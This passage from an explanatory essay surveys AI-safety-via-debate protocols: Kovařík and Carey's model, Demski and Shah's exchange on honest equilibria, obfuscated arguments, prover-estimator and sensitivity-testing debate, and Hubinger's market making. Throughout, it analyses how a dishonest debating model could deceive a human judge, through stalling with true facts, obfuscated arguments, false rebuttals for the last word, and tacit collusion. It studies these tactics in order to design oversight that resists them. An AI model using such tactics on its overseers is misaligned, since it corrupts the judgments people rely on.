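where *d* is the distance from an answer to the interval between *L* and *H*, and is zero inside it. Ada's best answer is therefore anything in that interval, whatever Ben says.

The truth doesn't appear in this formula, so an honest answer is a best response only if it lies between *L* and *H*. In that case, every other answer in the interval is also a best response. The debate is certain to produce the truth only if *L* and *H* both equal it.

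If the question depends on no more than *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so neither can keep the judge from learning the truth. This is much like Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition that each party can reveal as much as all the parties together. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, where most kinds of zero-sum rivalry lead to full disclosure in every equilibrium.

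### One feature too many

If the question depends on even one more feature than each debater can reveal, the answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when all its joints are sound (logicians call this kind of condition a *conjunction*), and they all are. Ada says the bridge is safe and uses her ten turns to reveal ten sound joints. Ben says it is unsafe and uses his to reveal the colour of the railings.

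If the bridge has ten joints, Ada has proved her case. If it has more, the judge has to estimate the chance that the remaining joints are sound. If there are *K* joints and each independently has a starting chance *p* of being sound, the estimate is *p* to the power *K* − *N*. The table shows the estimate when the correct answer is 100%.

| Starting chance that a joint is sound | 11 joints | 20 joints |
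|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | Almost 0% |

Ben wins many of these debates without offering any evidence that the bridge is unsafe. Kovařík and Carey produce the largest possible error by using features that the judge thinks have no chance of being perfect, so the estimate stays at zero even after Ada has revealed all but one of them.

A less naive judge would ask why Ben never mentioned a cracked joint. Ben knows the condition of every joint and would have gained by revealing a crack, so the judge would conclude that there isn't one. The sceptical judge made the same inference about the seller's missing load test, and it fails in the same way if Ben might not have inspected the joints.

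The judge could also let the debaters make broad claims, as Ada did when she counted primes. She would then claim that every joint is sound, and Ben would lose unless he could name a cracked one. In Shin's terms, the burden of proof would move to Ben. Kovařík and Carey leave broad claims out of their model but think these claims are probably critical to whether debate works.

Debate also does badly when every feature can reverse the answer. Imagine a lamp with twelve switches that is lit when an odd number of them are up, a rule known as *exclusive-or*. Flipping any one switch turns the lamp on or off. If the judge thinks that each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the positions of eleven switches doesn't help. With five turns each, the debaters can't reveal all twelve, so the judge's estimate stays at 50%. The only optimal answer is therefore 50%, even though the lamp is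 either on or off.

Now suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all twelve are up and the lamp is off. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is up, the judge decides that there are probably no more and confidently reverses their view. The last speaker can reveal another switch to reverse the judge's view again, or mention something irrelevant to leave it unchanged. If each debater has five turns, *L* is about 7% and *H* is about 93%. Any answer between those figures is optimal, and whoever speaks last can win with it.

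A debater can also stall by saying only true things. Suppose Ada needs six of her ten turns to show that a bridge is safe. Ben reveals that the steel came from a faulty batch. The manufacturer has treated the steel to correct the fault, but this is so unusual that the judge's estimate of the chance that the bridge is safe falls almost to zero until Ada uses a turn to prove it. Five objections like this leave her with five turns, one fewer than she needs. If each objection takes three turns to answer, two are enough.

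Kovařík and Carey build such a question by multiplying the original quantity by a factor that is 0 if a problem is present without its remedy, and 1 otherwise. The judge initially thinks the problem is very unlikely, so the factor doesn't change the estimate until Ben mentions the problem.

### Independent evidence and the last word

Debate is more reliable when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, like the product breakages in Chen and colleagues' prediction market. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. If we define a piece's strength as the logarithm of that factor, the strengths add.

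Each debater should therefore reveal the strongest evidence on their own side. The speaking order makes no difference, so *L* equals *H* and there is only one optimal answer. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a bridge is safe. The evidence in favour has strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1, where each unit doubles the odds, and the evidence against has strengths of 2, 1 and 1. With two turns each, Ada adds 5 and Ben subtracts 3, so the judge ends at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. All the evidence together would give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The error comes from the evidence the debaters had no turns left to present, and it would be zero if that evidence were equally strong on both sides.

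If the debaters start with their strongest evidence, the judge can sometimes stop early. A debater's later arguments can't be stronger than the latest one, so the judge can work out the most that the losing side could still add and end the debate if that wouldn't change the result. Kovařík and Carey also study debates in which each turn reveals only part of a feature and each feature on the list can matter at most half as much as the one before. In these debates, the error shrinks steadily as the debate gets longer, well before the debaters have revealed everything.

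An owner often won't know which kind of question she is asking. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If both give optimal answers, the last speaker gains the difference between the two answers, which can be as much as 0.86 in the lamp example. Tossing a coin for the order makes the debate fair but doesn't make it accurate. The largest error that optimal play allows is at least half the distance between *L* and *H*, or 43 percentage points for the lamp, so a large advantage for the last speaker is a sign that the debate isn't leading to the truth.

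The lack of such an advantage isn't very reassuring. In the debate about joints, the speaking order makes no difference even when the judge's estimate is 0.1% and the bridge is safe. It also makes no difference in the debate about the lamp if the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down.

### Is honesty the only equilibrium?

Debaters arguing in ordinary language can make false arguments that convince a judge until someone rebuts them, and the rebuttals may be false too. In the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. Honest arguments may also have defeaters, but these are false rebuttals that the judge believes at first.

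Demski worries that in a zero-sum debate, a debater who has already lost the argument gains nothing by conceding and might still win by making false rebuttals and getting the last word. He therefore proposes scoring each statement as soon as it is made. A debater who seems to defeat the previous statement gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2, while conceding scores 0.

In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill, and one AI model suggests buying a kitten. A second model objects that the person may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The second model gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first model replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The first model then gains 1 point and the second loses 2, and the second concedes.

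The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might end before anyone answers a lie. Suppose it ends after each turn with probability *p*, and an honest opponent will otherwise defeat any false rebuttal. A false rebuttal then scores 1 − 2(1 − *p*) on average. If *p* is 10%, that is −0.8, so conceding is better. If the penalty were 1 point, which would make the game zero-sum, the average would be +0.1 and lying would be better than conceding.

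If both debaters are honest under Demski's rule, neither gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But once the scores no longer add up to zero, both debaters may do better by not pointing out each other's mistakes. Kovařík and Carey had warned about such deals, and Demski accepts that his game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if false rebuttals are always available.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that an ordinary zero-sum debate already has an honest equilibrium. Suppose a finite tree of claims supports the true answer, where each claim follows from the ones below it and the judge can check those at the bottom. The honest debater states the answer and the claims directly beneath it. The opponent has to dispute one of those claims, and the honest debater supports it by stating the claims beneath it. However long the opponent keeps arguing, they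 eventually reach a claim that the judge can check, and the honest debater wins. If both debaters choose their answers at the same time, an honest one is guaranteed at least a 50% chance of winning, which is the value of the game.

Demski objected that the opponent might refuse to dispute any particular claim. In his example, a debater says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the honest debater asks which step of the correct argument is wrong, the liar says there must be a mistake somewhere, but finding it would take too long. If the judge lets the debate turn to the liar's argument instead, the debate may never reach anything the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that make each debater respond to the other's claims. He also agreed that his proof is less clear for debates of limited length, which may end before reaching the bottom of the tree.

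They came closer to agreement on when honesty is the only equilibrium. If honest arguments soon reach a point where no convincing rebuttal exists, the honest debater gets the last word and there is no dishonest equilibrium. If every statement has a convincing rebuttal, honesty may still be an equilibrium, but dishonesty is one too. Shah argued that no scoring rule can change this, because when every statement can be defeated, whether true or false, nothing in the game distinguishes an honest debater from a dishonest one.

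Demski's own rule has this problem. The first debater can lie, and the second may concede because the first would probably answer an honest rebuttal with another convincing lie. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, rebutting the lie is worthwhile only if the chance of such an answer is below 50%. Demski acknowledged the difficulty and added a note to the post admitting that he had given little argument for making the game non-zero-sum.

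However, honesty can be a weak equilibrium in a zero-sum debate. If the first debater has given the true answer and can defeat every lie, the second expects to lose whether they concede or lie, so they have no reason to concede. If the first debater sometimes misses a rebuttal, the second does better by lying. As Demski put it, players who lie only when they would otherwise have to concede could gradually replace honest ones.

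Demski suspects that a sufficiently intelligent debater could find a convincing rebuttal to anything, but that false rebuttals are harder to find than true ones. If so, training might still make models honest, even though the rules of the game don't favour honesty. That honesty would depend on the debaters' limited abilities, so it would become less secure as the debaters improved.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a set of rules for debate succeeds if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Shah's argument and the prime-counting example do not meet this standard when debaters have limited computing power, because both assume that the honest debater can find the mistake in a false argument. Some arguments contain flaws that neither debater can find.

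## Debate when neither side can find the flaw

Factoring large numbers is the simplest example. A computer can quickly tell whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor one that isn't. Suppose Ada and Ben debate a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both have run a primality test and know that the number is not prime, but Ada says it is. She divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false.

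Ben has to pick a claim to dispute. In the prime-counting debate he could pick a half where Ada's figure was wrong, because he knew the right counts. Here he would have to know where the factor is, which would mean factoring the number. If he guesses, he has a 99% chance of picking an interval with no factor in it, and Ada can truthfully defend her claim about it to the end. If he guesses correctly, she divides the interval into 100 smaller ones and he has to guess again. The debate takes about 150 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can check, and Ben wins only if he guesses right every time.

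Ada's case is an *obfuscated argument*, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater can locate with the computation they have. Making it takes her almost no effort, since she doesn't need to know where the factor is either. Ben can object that the primality test shows one of the claims must be false. But Ada can similarly object that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works, though she can't tell where.

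### Debates about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report this problem in debates between people. The questions were physics puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but not settle the question themselves.

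Some of the early problems had fairly simple fixes. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The fix was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had seen the debate only up to that statement. (Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate stood in.) A dishonest debater could also win by overstating a probability. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99%, a judge who picks the better forecast after the fact will side with the liar 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

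Obfuscation turned out to be easy, and they found no remedy for it. Suppose Ada has to defend a false claim F. She picks a related claim A that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. She can then split each claim in the same way, using a new claim with even odds. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and she doesn't know which. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

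An honest argument about the same puzzle can look much like a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano show honest arguments that had around 30 claims when less than half written out, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater on it. In both kinds of debate, one side says a long argument is probably sound and the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

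This leaves the judge with two bad rules to choose from. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can point to a flaw will accept Ada's 1,024 claims, but one who rejects long arguments that depend on every step will reject many true ones. Honest debaters can't always avoid such arguments, because experts often know things in a form they can't easily justify to a layperson. A physicist who has worked through hundreds of similar problems may see that one way of setting up a problem is cleaner than another. To defend that intuition in a debate, they have to replace it with a chain of small steps they never used themselves, and they may not be able to spot a mistake in it.

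The physics debates also undermined the hope, raised in the original proposal, that debate could settle questions whose full justification is far too long to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if picking steps at random would be likely to find a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that it can't be wrong unless many of its steps are.

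### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with the short arguments. In the simplest version of its method, Ada writes out every step of her reasoning, Ben points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each step has to be small enough for a person to judge. Ada's argument about factors fails under this rule because she would have to write out a division for every possible factor.

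If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than *T* steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is. (The debaters also have to predict what a person would say about each step, but those predictions don't cost the judge anything.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of debate for questions on which people's judgments vary. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the other model disputes this prediction, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments in this version grows with the square of *K*, which measures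 how sensitive the final answer is to changes in people's judgments. If those judgments all shift by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by up to *K* points.

The drawback of both versions is that Ada has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the same research, points out that a model may answer a question in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, while the version a person could check might be as long as the training data. Ada could save work by writing the short version and expanding only the one step Ben picks into smaller steps, but Ben would then have to know which short step is wrong, so he would again have to guess between intervals.

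The post describes one attempt to fix the shorter debates. Ben multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Ada, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a given interval. If she answers "no" as confidently as before, he can reveal the factor and show that she claims knowledge she doesn't have. But Ben can't always make up a hard problem to which he secretly knows the answer. For some problems based on cryptographic functions, making up a solved example is as hard as solving a given one. He would also need to show that his problem is about as hard as the one under debate, and the post leaves open how to make that comparison precise.

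### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Ben an easier job than finding the false claim. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Ada, the *prover*, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The rules depend on how delicate Ada's argument is, which the paper measures by its *stability*, ρ. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

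For example, suppose the bridge owner wants to know whether a rust treatment works, and will believe whatever most of the 99 published papers on it conclude. Ada says that 66 of them are sound and find that it works. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 of them were picked at random to be wrong, the majority would always be overturned, but each paper would be wrong with a probability of only 17/66. So ρ is 66/17, or a little under 4. If the conclusion needed all 99 papers, a single error would overturn it. If one paper were picked at random to be wrong, each would be wrong with a probability of only 1/99, so ρ would be 99.

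The debate has *d* levels of sub-claims and goes as follows.

1. Ada answers the main question, and Ben gives a probability that the claim is true. Ada receives an opening payment of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied, on average, by the probability Ben gave to her answer.
2. Ada says whether Ben's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also lists sub-claims that together settle the claim by an agreed rule, such as a majority vote.
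3. Ben gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Ben's probabilities fixes an answer to each sub-claim, and the rule turns these into an answer to the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Ada said "too low", she receives that answer minus Ben's earlier probability, multiplied by the weight for the round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed.
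5. Ada picks one sub-claim. It becomes the claim for the next round, with Ben's probability for it attached.
6. At the bottom level, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Ben loses whatever Ada receives. The weight starts at 1/ρᵈ and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 when the judge decides.

If Ada is honest, Ben does best to be honest too. In the debate about the rust treatment, Ada correctly says that it works. The table shows her average payments in that debate, with one level of sub-claims and ρ set at 4.

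| Ben's estimates | Opening payment | Comparison with the papers | Judge | Ada's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% for the treatment, then honest about the papers | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20% for the treatment, then false estimates to match | 0.0125 | 0 | At least 0.20 | At least 0.2125 |

Ben saves 0.05 on the opening payment by denying that the treatment works. If he then tells the truth about the papers, his estimates imply that the treatment does work, and Ada collects a quarter of the 80-point gap. To avoid this, he has to shade his estimates for the papers until they also imply 20%. Because ρ is 4, he must then be off by at least 80 ÷ 4 = 20 points on some paper. Ada picks that paper, the judge reads it, and she collects the 20 points at full weight. An error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next, and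 the weight grows by the same factor, so Ben never reduces his loss by postponing it.

### Why obfuscation earns nothing

Now return to the 100 intervals, and suppose that the judge could search one of them but not all. Ben gives the claim that the number is prime a probability of zero. He doesn't know where the factor is, so he estimates that each interval has a 99% chance of being empty, and that exactly one of them isn't. These estimates agree with each other, so Ada earns nothing from the comparison. She has to pick an interval and say which way he is wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 when the interval is empty and loses 0.99 when it isn't. Her average is

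0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying "too high" also has an average payoff of zero. Ada could profit only if she knew more than Ben about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't know either.

The general proof has to deal with provers who know something about where their flaws are. It builds Ben's estimates by repeated correction, starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Ada's way of picking claims would profit from the estimates on average, the proof adjusts them in the direction that removes the profit. Each adjustment brings the estimates closer to the truth, so after a limited number of them Ada can no longer tell Ben's estimates from the true answers well enough to gain more than a chosen small amount. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because it uses the true answers. It proves only that a strategy of moderate size exists,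 and training would have to find it some other way.

The main theorem has two parts. The first, *completeness*, concerns an honest prover who can answer every sub-claim in her argument correctly and whose argument has stability ρ. She can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any opponent, however powerful. The second, *soundness*, says that for any strategy of Ada's, Ben has a strategy that holds her average payment to

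(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is as small as the designer likes. Soundness does not require stability. A prover with a delicate argument may lose when she is right, but she can't profit by being wrong.

Together, the two parts imply that if the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, Ada answers more than 1 − 5ε of them correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first. This requirement is demanding. With two levels of sub-claims and ρ at 4, guaranteeing 95% accuracy means each condition can fail on only about one question in 6,400. Ada has to go first because Ben's estimates are built to resist one particular way of picking claims. The paper therefore recommends updating Ben several times after each update to Ada. According to the paper, the owner can tell from Ada's average payment whether training has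 worked, though this is true only if Ben is close to his best response.

Ben's strategy can also be very large. The proof's limit on its size is proportional to

*q* × 2³*q* × *n* × *d*² ÷ η²,

where the exponent of 2 is three times *q*, *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level and *n* is the length of the question. With nine sub-claims, the power of 2 is about 134 million. With 99, it has 90 digits, so nobody could use this strategy in the debate about rust. The exponential growth comes from step 3, where Ben has to give a probability for every combination of answers. The paper treats *q* as a small fixed number.

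A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, and the results above come from the corrected version. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on the protocol and found that the theory's assumptions did not hold.

Barnes accepted the proof, but in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, she argued that the protocol doesn't resolve the examples from the physics debates. A judge could always have avoided deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was avoiding deception without also ignoring honest arguments with the same structure, and the new protocol still rejects those if they are delicate.

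### Testing for sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Ben's estimates with a test and a random draw. Ada again states an answer, lists sub-claims and says which are true. Ben then works out ρ for her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, by a method explained below, and she has to defend her answer to it in the same way at the next level. After *d* levels, the judge checks the one claim that remains, and Ada wins if she was right about it.

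Li and colleagues calculate ρ with a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to stability. A set of sub-claims is *decisive* if reversing Ada's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Ben gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every decisive set add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ. Ben uses weights with that total and picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

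In the debate about rust, every decisive set includes at least 17 of the 66 papers that Ada says support the treatment. Ben gives each of those 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others none, for a total of 66/17. He therefore picks one of the 66 at random. If the conclusion needs all 99 papers, each paper is a decisive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 99.

The weights can differ. Suppose the owner will believe in the treatment only if most papers support it and one safety certificate is genuine. The certificate gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ to 4.9. Ben picks the certificate about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time. A single essential piece of evidence does little harm because Ben can check it often.

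The proof that this catches liars takes three steps.

1. Suppose Ada's answer is false. By the agreed rule, correct answers to all the sub-claims would give the correct conclusion. Her answers give a false one, so some of them are wrong. Correcting those would reverse the conclusion, so they form a decisive set.
2. The weights in a decisive set add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Ben therefore picks one of the wrong answers with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
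3. If he does, Ada has to defend a false answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies there. After *d* levels, the probability that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρᵈ. The judge then finds that she is wrong.

Ben only has to understand how Ada's conclusion depends on her answers. He doesn't need to know which answer is false, so it doesn't help Ada to hide the flaw from both herself and him.

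If ρ is 4 at each of two levels, a single debate is only guaranteed to catch a false answer with probability 1/16. The owner can repeat the debate, and the chance that a false answer survives 72 runs is at most (15/16)⁷², or just under 1%. Checking everything would mean judging 99 × 99 = 9,801 claims. The table gives the number of runs needed to catch a false answer with 99% probability, for an argument supported by two-thirds of 99 sub-claims and for one that needs all 99.

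| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Runs if ρ = 4 | Runs if ρ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 17 | 454 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 72 | About 45,000 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 293 | About 4.5 million |

In the last column, sampling takes more work than checking every claim once. Dividing such an argument into smaller pieces doesn't help. A chain of 1,024 steps can be split in half ten times, so that ρ is only 2 at each level, but over ten levels those factors multiply to 2¹⁰, which is 1,024 again.

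The calculation assumes that the judge's answers are true. If the judge were unpredictably wrong on about 1% of claims, an honest Ada would lose at least one of 72 runs about half the time. The owner would then have to look at how often she loses, which would be about 1% of runs if she is honest and at least about 6% if she isn't. The owner would need more runs to tell these rates apart reliably.

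### In what sense honesty is dominant

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. Their guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question instead of on average, and because neither debater has to know the other's strategy. If Ada has a true answer and an argument that passes the test, she always wins, whatever Ben does, so no other strategy could earn her more.

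But Ada needs an argument that passes. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the treatment, so the treatment works by the owner's standard. If Ada says so, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, so her ρ is 50 and she loses at once. She does better by claiming that 66 papers support it. Sixteen of her claims are then false, but Ben finds one of them only 24% of the time, so she wins a single debate 76% of the time. Repeating the debate removes nearly all of this advantage, since she would survive 17 runs less than 1% of the time, but she still never wins by telling the truth.

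Ada's outcome under the protocol is also almost the same as it would be if the treatment didn't work. With 49 papers in favour, a claim of 66 contains 17 false answers, and Ben finds one 26% of the time. So honesty is Ada's dominant strategy on questions where the truth has a robust argument that she knows how to make. On other questions, she can lose by being honest and may do slightly better by lying.

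Ben's strategy is "dominant" in a looser sense than usual. The rules tell him to pick sub-claims at random, which wins often enough against any lie. But if he knows which answer is false, he does better to pick it directly. With two levels, he would then win every time instead of once in 16. The owner has no reason to object, since she wants him to catch lies. If Ada is honest and passes the test, he loses whatever he does.

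Ben has little opportunity to be dishonest, because he makes no claims about rust. His test is a calculation that anyone could repeat, and his choice could come from a random number generator. The owner may therefore not need a second debater, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that sometimes she doesn't. If a task's result stays the same when up to some fraction of the human judgments in it are wrong, a single model can prove to a checker that it has done the task correctly. In one of their protocols, the number of judgments the checker needs is proportional to one divided by that fraction. They regard this tolerance for error as a natural condition, since an answer that one human error could overturn doesn't mean much.

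Their method counts every judgment equally, so it can't account for a safety certificate mattering more than any one paper. It also needs the whole task set out in advance, whereas Ada can work out her sub-claims as the debate proceeds. It has the same limit, too. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof that no single-model method of this kind works for all tasks, because when a result depends on every judgment, the checker has to verify every one.

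### How few checks are enough

No protocol could do much better than Li and colleagues' without using some further source of information. They prove that if every step of an argument has a ρ at least as high as some fixed value, then anyone who can only put questions to the judge, and who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε, needs at least

(1 − 2ε) ρᵈ

answers. With ρ at 4, two levels and 99% reliability, that is 16 answers, against the 72 runs calculated above. The two figures grow in the same way as arguments get deeper.

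The debate about rust shows why. Whichever papers a checker tends to read, some set of 17 of Ada's 66 papers gets no more than a proportional share of the checker's attention. A checker who reads two papers therefore has at most a 52% chance of reading one from that set. If those 17 are the false ones and the checker reads none of them, everything looks the same as if Ada were telling the truth. The proof extends this to arguments with several levels by choosing such a set at each level. It assumes that the checker sees the whole argument from the start and has an honest Ben's help, so the result also applies to debates in which Ben has less information.

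The limit counts every question put to the judge, including those Ben answers himself by predicting the judge's answer, so it mainly limits the debaters' work. If Ben had the resources to predict the judge's answer to all 9,801 claims, he could point to a false one and the judge would need to check only that claim, as in doubly-efficient debate.

Li and colleagues see two ways a protocol might get past the limit. One is to use Ben's knowledge of the subject, since a model that can answer the same questions as Ada may be better than a random draw at finding where her argument is weak. The other is to use something about how the judge thinks. Mathematicians have much stronger methods for checking a computation when they can examine the program that runs it, but nobody can examine a person's judgment that way, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods will carry over.

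### True arguments that lose

Both protocols reject true arguments that depend on every step. Li and colleagues' version rejects them immediately. In prover-estimator debate, they fail when Ben spreads his doubt thinly across the steps. Suppose Ada gives a sound argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, in a one-level debate with ρ set at 4. Ben denies her conclusion and says that each step has a 99% chance of being correct, with exactly one mistake among them. Ada picks a step, the judge confirms it, and she earns 0.01 instead of the 0.0625 she would have earned with a robust argument. Ben gave the same estimates for the 100 intervals, so the estimates that hold a liar to zero also leave an honest prover with almost nothing.

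Mathematical proofs, including the proof that the primality test works, are the clearest case, and a narrow majority is another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted debate to help train models to draft laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract is sound only if every passage is sound, so its ρ is at least the number of passages. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a document if the models can write out the whole justification, but the later protocols can't shorten the work.

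Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural, arguing that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if any of them were wrong. This defense is reasonable when the judgments are fuzzy. If a judge is right about each step 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the judge will get 100 steps in a row right only 37% of the time. The defense is less persuasive when each step is nearly certain, as in a careful proof.

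Extra evidence can sometimes make a delicate argument more robust. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each step and taking a vote. The guarantee against dishonest provers then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol can't check. If all the evidence for one step can be wrong together, a dishonest prover can falsify that step's evidence and leave the rest alone. An argument with 100 necessary steps then still has a ρ of at least 100, however many pieces of evidence support each step.

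The same paper expresses the hope that important questions will divide into those that depend on exact reasoning and those that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. A computer could check formal proofs for the first kind, and debate could handle the second. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected don't fit neatly into either group. They were long chains of claims in ordinary language, so no proof checker could have read them, and a mistake at any of many points could have changed the answer.

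## A market that predicts a judge's final opinion

The judge's verdict at the end of a debate determines who is rewarded. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a prediction market on the judge's final opinion. One AI model forecasts that opinion, and a second model looks for arguments that will change the forecast.

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* is an earlier proposal to pay for changes of mind. She imagines an expert who can't forge evidence but can choose which evidence to show you. You pay the expert each time you change your mind within a set period. An expert who stopped while you were still wrong would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change your mind once more. You could cheat the expert by never admitting you had changed your mind, so Grace suggests committing in advance to act on whatever opinion you officially hold at the end.

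Suppose the bridge owner asks an engineer to judge whether the bridge is safe. In Hubinger's version, Ada makes the forecasts and Ben finds the arguments.

1. Ada forecasts the probability that the engineer will finally give to "the bridge is safe".
2. Ben sees her forecast and writes an argument meant to move it as far as possible, in either direction.
3. Ada reads the argument and makes a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until her forecasts stop changing.
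4. The engineer reads all of Ben's arguments and gives a final probability, *J*.

Ada receives a logarithmic score for every forecast *p*, with the engineer's opinion in place of an observed outcome:

*J* ln *p* + (1 − *J*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* equals *J*. Ben's reward for each argument is the distance between Ada's forecasts before and after it. After training, the owner discards Ben and asks only Ada her questions.

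Hubinger bases Ben's payment on a trader who can influence the event he bets on. Suppose contracts on "safe" and "not safe" each cost 50 cents, and the trader has $100. If he has an argument that will raise the probability of "safe" to 80%, he can buy 200 "safe" contracts worth $160 on average. If he has one that will lower it to 40%, he can buy 200 "not safe" contracts worth $120 on average. He makes the most money by choosing the argument that moves the probability furthest from the current price.

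### A forecast that moves twice

Suppose Ada starts at 50%. Ben points out that the bridge passed a load test, and she moves to 80%. He then points out that the test used lorries much lighter than the ones that cross the bridge now, and she moves to 60%. Ben has nothing else that would make a difference, and the engineer also ends at 60%.

| Ada's forecast | Ada's score | Ben's pay for the argument just made |
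|---|---|---|
| 50%, before any argument | −0.693 | – |
| 80%, after the load test | −0.778 | 0.30 |
| 60%, after the rebuttal | −0.673 | 0.20 |

Ben earns 0.50 in total, first for making an argument and then for undermining it. Ada's scores total −2.144. If she had forecast 60% all three times, they would have totaled −2.019, and Ben would have earned nothing. Her 80% forecast was a mistake because the engineer was going to hear the rebuttal too. After enough similar cases, she should learn to allow for the rebuttal before Ben makes it.

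The stable point is a forecast that no further argument can change. Ada can't improve on that forecast, because she is already predicting the engineer's final opinion, and Ben can't earn anything by arguing.

### The engineer's opinion and the truth

The bridge's actual safety affects these payments only through what the engineer comes to believe. Suppose the bridge has some harmless rust, but the engineer distrusts rust and can't follow the technical argument that it is harmless. Ada's forecast might then settle at 10% even though the bridge is safe, because she is honestly reporting what she expects the engineer to believe.

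Hubinger calls the stable forecast an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium, meaning what the judge would believe after hearing every argument, and accepts that false arguments might still convince the judge more than true ones. Hubinger argues that the market is preferable to debate because a debate tests only the two answers the debaters defend, while Ben can argue for any answer.

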